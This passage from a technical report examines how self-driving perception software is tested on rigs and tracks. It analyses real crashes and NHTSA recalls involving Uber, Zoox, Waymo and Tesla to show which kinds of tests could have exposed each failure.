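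Adding virtual objects to real sensor data may also be harder with a full-size car. The researchers tracked the model car with infrared cameras to within a millimetre. If a full-size car is travelling at 50 km/h and the rig places a virtual pedestrian using a car position that is 50 milliseconds old, the pedestrian is 0.7 metres out of place.

A physical dummy avoids this problem. Light, laser pulses and radio waves reflect from it at the true distance and angle, so every sensor receives a consistent signal. Dummies are the only option in the table above that tests the whole chain from the lens to the brakes without artificial signals. But a dummy on a moving platform doesn't hesitate or turn its head, and a detector may recognize its familiar shape and clothing more easily than a real person's. A track with one dummy also lacks the crowds and parked cars that make detection harder on a street.

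### Cost, speed and repeatability

Real equipment can't run faster than real time, and every rig tests one car or computer at a time. If a scenario took one minute on a bench and ten minutes on a track, including reset time, the 100,000 combinations of the van scenario would take 69 days of continuous testing on the bench and almost two years on the track. A thousand ordinary computers, each taking 176 seconds per scenario, could simulate them all in about five hours.

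More realistic tests usually cost more. *MMRHP* (2025) calls full-size vehicle-in-the-loop testing the most faithful option but prohibitively expensive and very slow, and proposes a miniature platform instead. Small-scale tests can still take a long time, however. The 311 test runs by Lambertenghi and colleagues took more than 185 hours.

Tests that inject data are the easiest to repeat because the computer receives the same values each time, although its internal timing can still vary. Repeating a test that stimulates a whole sensor also requires keeping the position and brightness of the stimulus the same. Langer and colleagues placed their tablets by eye, which they acknowledge is hard to reproduce. On a track, the sun and the wetness of the road also change between runs.

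Developers therefore have to choose which scenarios to run on a rig. Those that the car passes narrowly in simulation are good candidates, because a small extra delay can change the result. The van scenario with a gap of 0.4 metres is more useful than one with a gap of 10 metres. But choosing only by simulated results would miss faults that the simulator doesn't model, such as condensation on the lens, so the selection should also include some ordinary scenarios.

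## Recalls and crash investigations of vehicles on the road

Developers normally put driving software on public roads only after it has passed their own tests, so a dangerous failure in traffic often means those tests missed something. Two US agencies publish accounts of such failures. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes in depth, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates possible defects and publishes the short report that a company files for each recall. Robotaxi companies own their cars, so a recall usually means a software update or new limits on where the cars drive.

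A perception team needs to know whether the software failed to recognise something, recognised it but made a wrong decision, or failed to detect that a sensor's view had degraded.

### The pedestrian death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h with a safety driver at the wheel. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB reconstructed how the software had interpreted her:

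| Time before impact | Object class | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
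| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was still about 50 metres away, and it needed about 40 metres to stop at the deceleration used in the earlier braking example. But whenever the software changed her classification, it ignored her previous positions when predicting her path, so it did not detect that a single object was moving steadily towards the car's lane. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

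The software was also designed to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking hard for false detections. This delay removed the last chance to slow down. The car hit her at 63 km/h, but if it had braked at once, from about 22 metres away, it would have slowed to about 44 km/h.

The Tempe crash involved both wrong perception and a wrong decision. A test that checked only whether the software reported an object in the right place would have passed. A unit test could have exposed the problem with the prediction rule by passing in an object that moves sideways at walking pace while its class changes, and requiring the predicted path to cross the lane. But the code did what its designers intended, so someone would first have had to decide that the predicted path should cross the lane.

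Uber later simulated the crash with revised software, which classified Herzberg correctly from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. This suggests the sensor data contained enough information to classify her correctly. It is weaker evidence that the revised software would classify other pedestrians correctly, since the engineers already knew this case.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. Sorting crashes by official cause alone would therefore put this one under human error.

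### People and signs that the software missed

The clearest perception failure in recent recalls involved Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a Zoox car that was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second could lose track of a person lying right beside it and then drive off. Zoox argued that the software was very unlikely to lose track of a person while the car was moving, and that a separate system would detect an impact.

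Public benchmarks would be a poor check for this failure because they mostly show people standing or walking at some distance from a moving car. If the person lay too close for any laser beam to hit, Waymo Open's scoring would not count the miss.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a freeway ramp closure sign and into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo wrote that the cars "did not recognize" the signs, so these six events count as missed perception. It did not say whether a network had failed to detect the signs or other code had failed to interpret them.

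### Correct perception and a wrong decision

A day after the second group of Phoenix events, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour (64 km/h). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down but drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. It first restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, while it worked on a final remedy.

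The software had detected the hazard, so this looks like a wrong decision. Perception was also partly at fault if the software had rated the water as probably shallow, but Waymo did not publish the software's depth estimate or its confidence in it.

The cause of the school-bus recall is better explained. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Waymo's cars slowed down or stopped, but some moved off again while the bus was still signalling. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced this to a feature that keeps its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the way and prioritized moving aside over staying stopped.

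A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do, and those predictions triggered the existing feature in the wrong situation. An object-detection test and a unit test of the unchanged feature could both have passed before and after the release. Similarly, Autoware's functions could pass when tested separately even though the car's bumper hit an obstacle. The team needed a test that ran prediction and planning together beside a stopped bus.

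How this failure is classified also depends on how a company divides its software. Autoware counts prediction as part of perception, so its developers might call this a perception failure. But the car had apparently recognised the bus and its signals, so "wrong decision" describes the failure better.

### Fixes that did not end the problem

Waymo validated the school-bus update, then installed it between 5 and 17 November 2025. The company knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the behaviour and no collisions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

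Incidents continued after the update. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted five after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem, according to a district letter described by The Robot Report. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update.

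The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and almost a year passed between the update and the new inquiry. If there had been 20 incidents in the first two months and 30 in the next twelve, most would have come after the update even though the monthly rate had fallen from 10 to 2.5. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total count is withheld from the public documents, so outsiders can't do this calculation with the real numbers. Waymo reported that it had received no citations since March.

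The incidents continued, so passing the validation was not enough to show that the update had fixed the problem. The update may have corrected one cause and left others, or it may have worked only in the situations that Waymo's engineers tested. NHTSA has not yet determined which.

Failures in freeway construction zones followed a similar course. After the events in Phoenix, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May 2026, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area nevertheless drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

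Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn, eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. California's regulator banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company then suspended freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November it filed another recall, number 26E086, for 4,488 vehicles. Some coverage confuses the June and November freeway recalls. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxi* mentions a report that gives the June figure, 3,871 vehicles, for November.

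### Cases that the record leaves open

Waymo's explanation for the June recall is that the cars entered construction zones because the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone. Either failure could explain what the seven cars in the Bay Area did, and the cause may have differed between cars.

If the software did not recognise that the cones closed the lane, engineers could reproduce the failure with labelled recordings, but if it recognised the closure and treated another hazard as more urgent, it would score perfectly on the same recordings. Waymo's remedy improved the recognition of construction zones, changed the software's priorities and made the cars slow down when they might be in such a zone. Because these changes were made together, nobody could tell from the results on the road which fault had been more important.

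Even less is public about the November incidents. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo described the circumstances as unusual and was still working on a remedy. There were no collisions or injuries. The repeated pattern suggests the June update did not fix every cause, but it doesn't show whether the remaining problem was in what the software recognized or in what it prioritized.

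Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, having finished updating the software on 6 November. This recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The tracker may have dropped the officer once the officer was hidden, or the planner may have stopped obeying an instruction that was still valid. Single frames can't show which component failed, so a test has to cover the whole sequence, as with the traffic light hidden by snow.

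Short descriptions of older recalls are also unclear. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) lists one that concerned a car's "detection response" to poles, which could mean that the car failed to detect a pole or failed to respond to one. The article also mentions a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. Both federal agencies have opened investigations into that collision.

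### Smoke and blinded cameras

A perception module outputs the same empty list of objects whether the road is empty or the sensors can't detect what is on it. The software therefore needs a separate way to detect when the sensors' view has become poor.

Zoox's smoke recall may be an example. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), heavy smoke hid the scene of a fire from an empty Zoox car on 20 June 2026, and no cones closed off the area. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote employee guided it back out, and firefighters then put up cones. Zoox found no similar events and no injuries. It recalled the software on 105 vehicles and released an update on 15 July.

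Zoox described the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". Smoke is a hazard that a car should recognise, so this can count as missed perception. But smoke also obstructs cameras and lidar, and the software may have failed to detect that their view was blocked. The report does not describe what each sensor measured, so the case could belong in either group.

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla directly concerns impaired sensors. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires a human driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. When Tesla stopped using radar in 2021, it introduced software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and to warn the driver.

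NHTSA opened a first inquiry in October 2024 and closed it in March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) gives the findings. NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. At 100 km/h, a driver who needs two seconds to react travels 56 metres before braking, so such a warning comes too late to help.

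Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These crashes therefore involved both a missed detection and a failure to notice or warn about the impaired view. A better detector would help only if the images still contained enough information to find the vehicle. Otherwise, the system has to slow down or hand over to the driver in time.

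Tesla began developing an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had installed the update, or in which cars.

The agency has since moved to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. That is the number of cars equipped with the system, so dividing the nine crashes by it would not give a failure rate. NHTSA's opening summary lists six more recent incidents for review. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

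In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests, with answers due by 12 August, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). One concerns an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "Radar saves us", and another concerns a 2024 change that turned the warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. NHTSA can close the case or seek a recall, but appears not to have announced a decision by early December 2026.

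### Tests that might have found these failures

The companies have not published the tests they ran before these failures. The last two columns of this table are therefore inferences from the descriptions of what went wrong:

| Failure | Kind of failure | Test that could still pass | Test that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in Tempe | Wrong perception, then a wrong decision | Object positions compared with labels | Simulated pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk |
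| Person lying beside a Zoox car | Missed perception | Benchmark of people standing and walking | Clip in which the person must stay on the object list |
| Closed ramps in Phoenix | Missed perception | Scores for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists | Clips with labelled closure signs |
| Flooded road | Probably a wrong decision | Clip that checks only for detected water | Simulated flood that requires a stop |
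| School bus | Wrong decision | Clip that checks for the bus and its lights | Simulated bus that keeps signalling while the car waits |
| Closed freeway lanes | Unknown | Clip that checks for cones | Simulated closure with another hazard nearby |
| Officer hidden from view | Unknown | Detection in separate frames | Sequence in which a vehicle passes in front of the officer |
| Heavy smoke | Missed perception or an unnoticed impaired view | Benchmark in clear air | Recorded smoke, with a requirement to slow down |
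| Tesla cameras in glare or dust | Impaired sensor not noticed, with missed vehicles | Detection scores on clear images | Glare recordings scored by how early the warning comes |

Several of the tests in the last column are closed-loop because the failure was in what the car did after sensing the scene. Perception tests are still useful in these cases. For example, engineers could use a clip of a closed ramp to check with little effort whether the software recognises the sign before they simulate the drive.

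The table is also easier to write after the failures have happened. A developer planning tests in 2025 would have had to think of a case in which the car's software concluded that the car was blocking a bus, along with thousands of other combinations that never caused trouble. It is more realistic to turn each failure into several varied tests and hide some of them from the engineers who write the fix.

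### How far official reports can be trusted

These cases can't show what share of failures perception causes. NHTSA publishes recalls and investigations, but not the millions of times a car handled a closed lane or school bus correctly. A perception miss that had no visible effect may also go unrecorded, as in Motional's driving logs.

The number of recalled vehicles is also a poor guide to how often a failure occurs. Waymo estimated that all 3,791 vehicles in the flood recall had the defect, because they ran the affected system, but its report describes a single event.

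In a recall report, the company summarises what happened, and the law requires it to describe the safety defect but not to publish its engineering analysis. NHTSA's form has a field for the cause, which is blank in Waymo's school-bus, flood and June construction-zone reports and in Zoox's smoke report. Waymo explained the school-bus failure elsewhere on the form, but the other three reports give outsiders little they can use to check the companies' accounts. The Tempe report is much more informative because the NTSB's investigators examined the software's logs and interviewed the people involved, but few failures are investigated so closely.

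### Crash rates of whole fleets

Recall reports contain only failures, so they need to be read alongside crash rates, which also account for uneventful driving. The usual method is to multiply the crash rate of human drivers by the distance the driverless fleet covered, then compare the result with the fleet's actual number of crashes. For example, if human drivers have one crash of a certain kind per million miles, a fleet that drives 50 million miles would be expected to have 50. If it has four, its rate is 92 percent lower than the human rate.

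*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), a study by Waymo researchers, found that the company's driverless cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than the human benchmarks. Waymo has since put the reduction in serious crashes at 95 percent, a figure Rivers repeats in his report on the November recalls.

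These large differences are better evidence of overall safety than a list of recalls. Waymo produced the figures itself, although companies have to report many of the underlying crashes to NHTSA. The comparison also depends on using the same types of road. Kusano and colleagues compared driving on surface streets, so their result does not cover the freeways where Waymo's cars entered construction zones in 2026.

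A fleet can have a low crash rate and still be recalled repeatedly. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus behaviour behind its 2025 recall or from the closed-lane incidents in November. Those events would not raise its crash rate, even though a child crossing in front of the bus or a worker standing in the closed lane could have been killed.

Crash rates measure the whole system, including how slowly the car drives and how early it brakes. Many changes in perception also don't show up clearly in them. In the earlier example with invented traffic figures, a detector that missed one person in 10,000 caused one death in 10 million hours. Three thousand cars driving 12 hours a day would cover about 13 million hours a year and cause 1.3 deaths a year on average. If a new network missed twice as many people, the average would rise to 2.6, but about one year in four would still have no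 more than one death.
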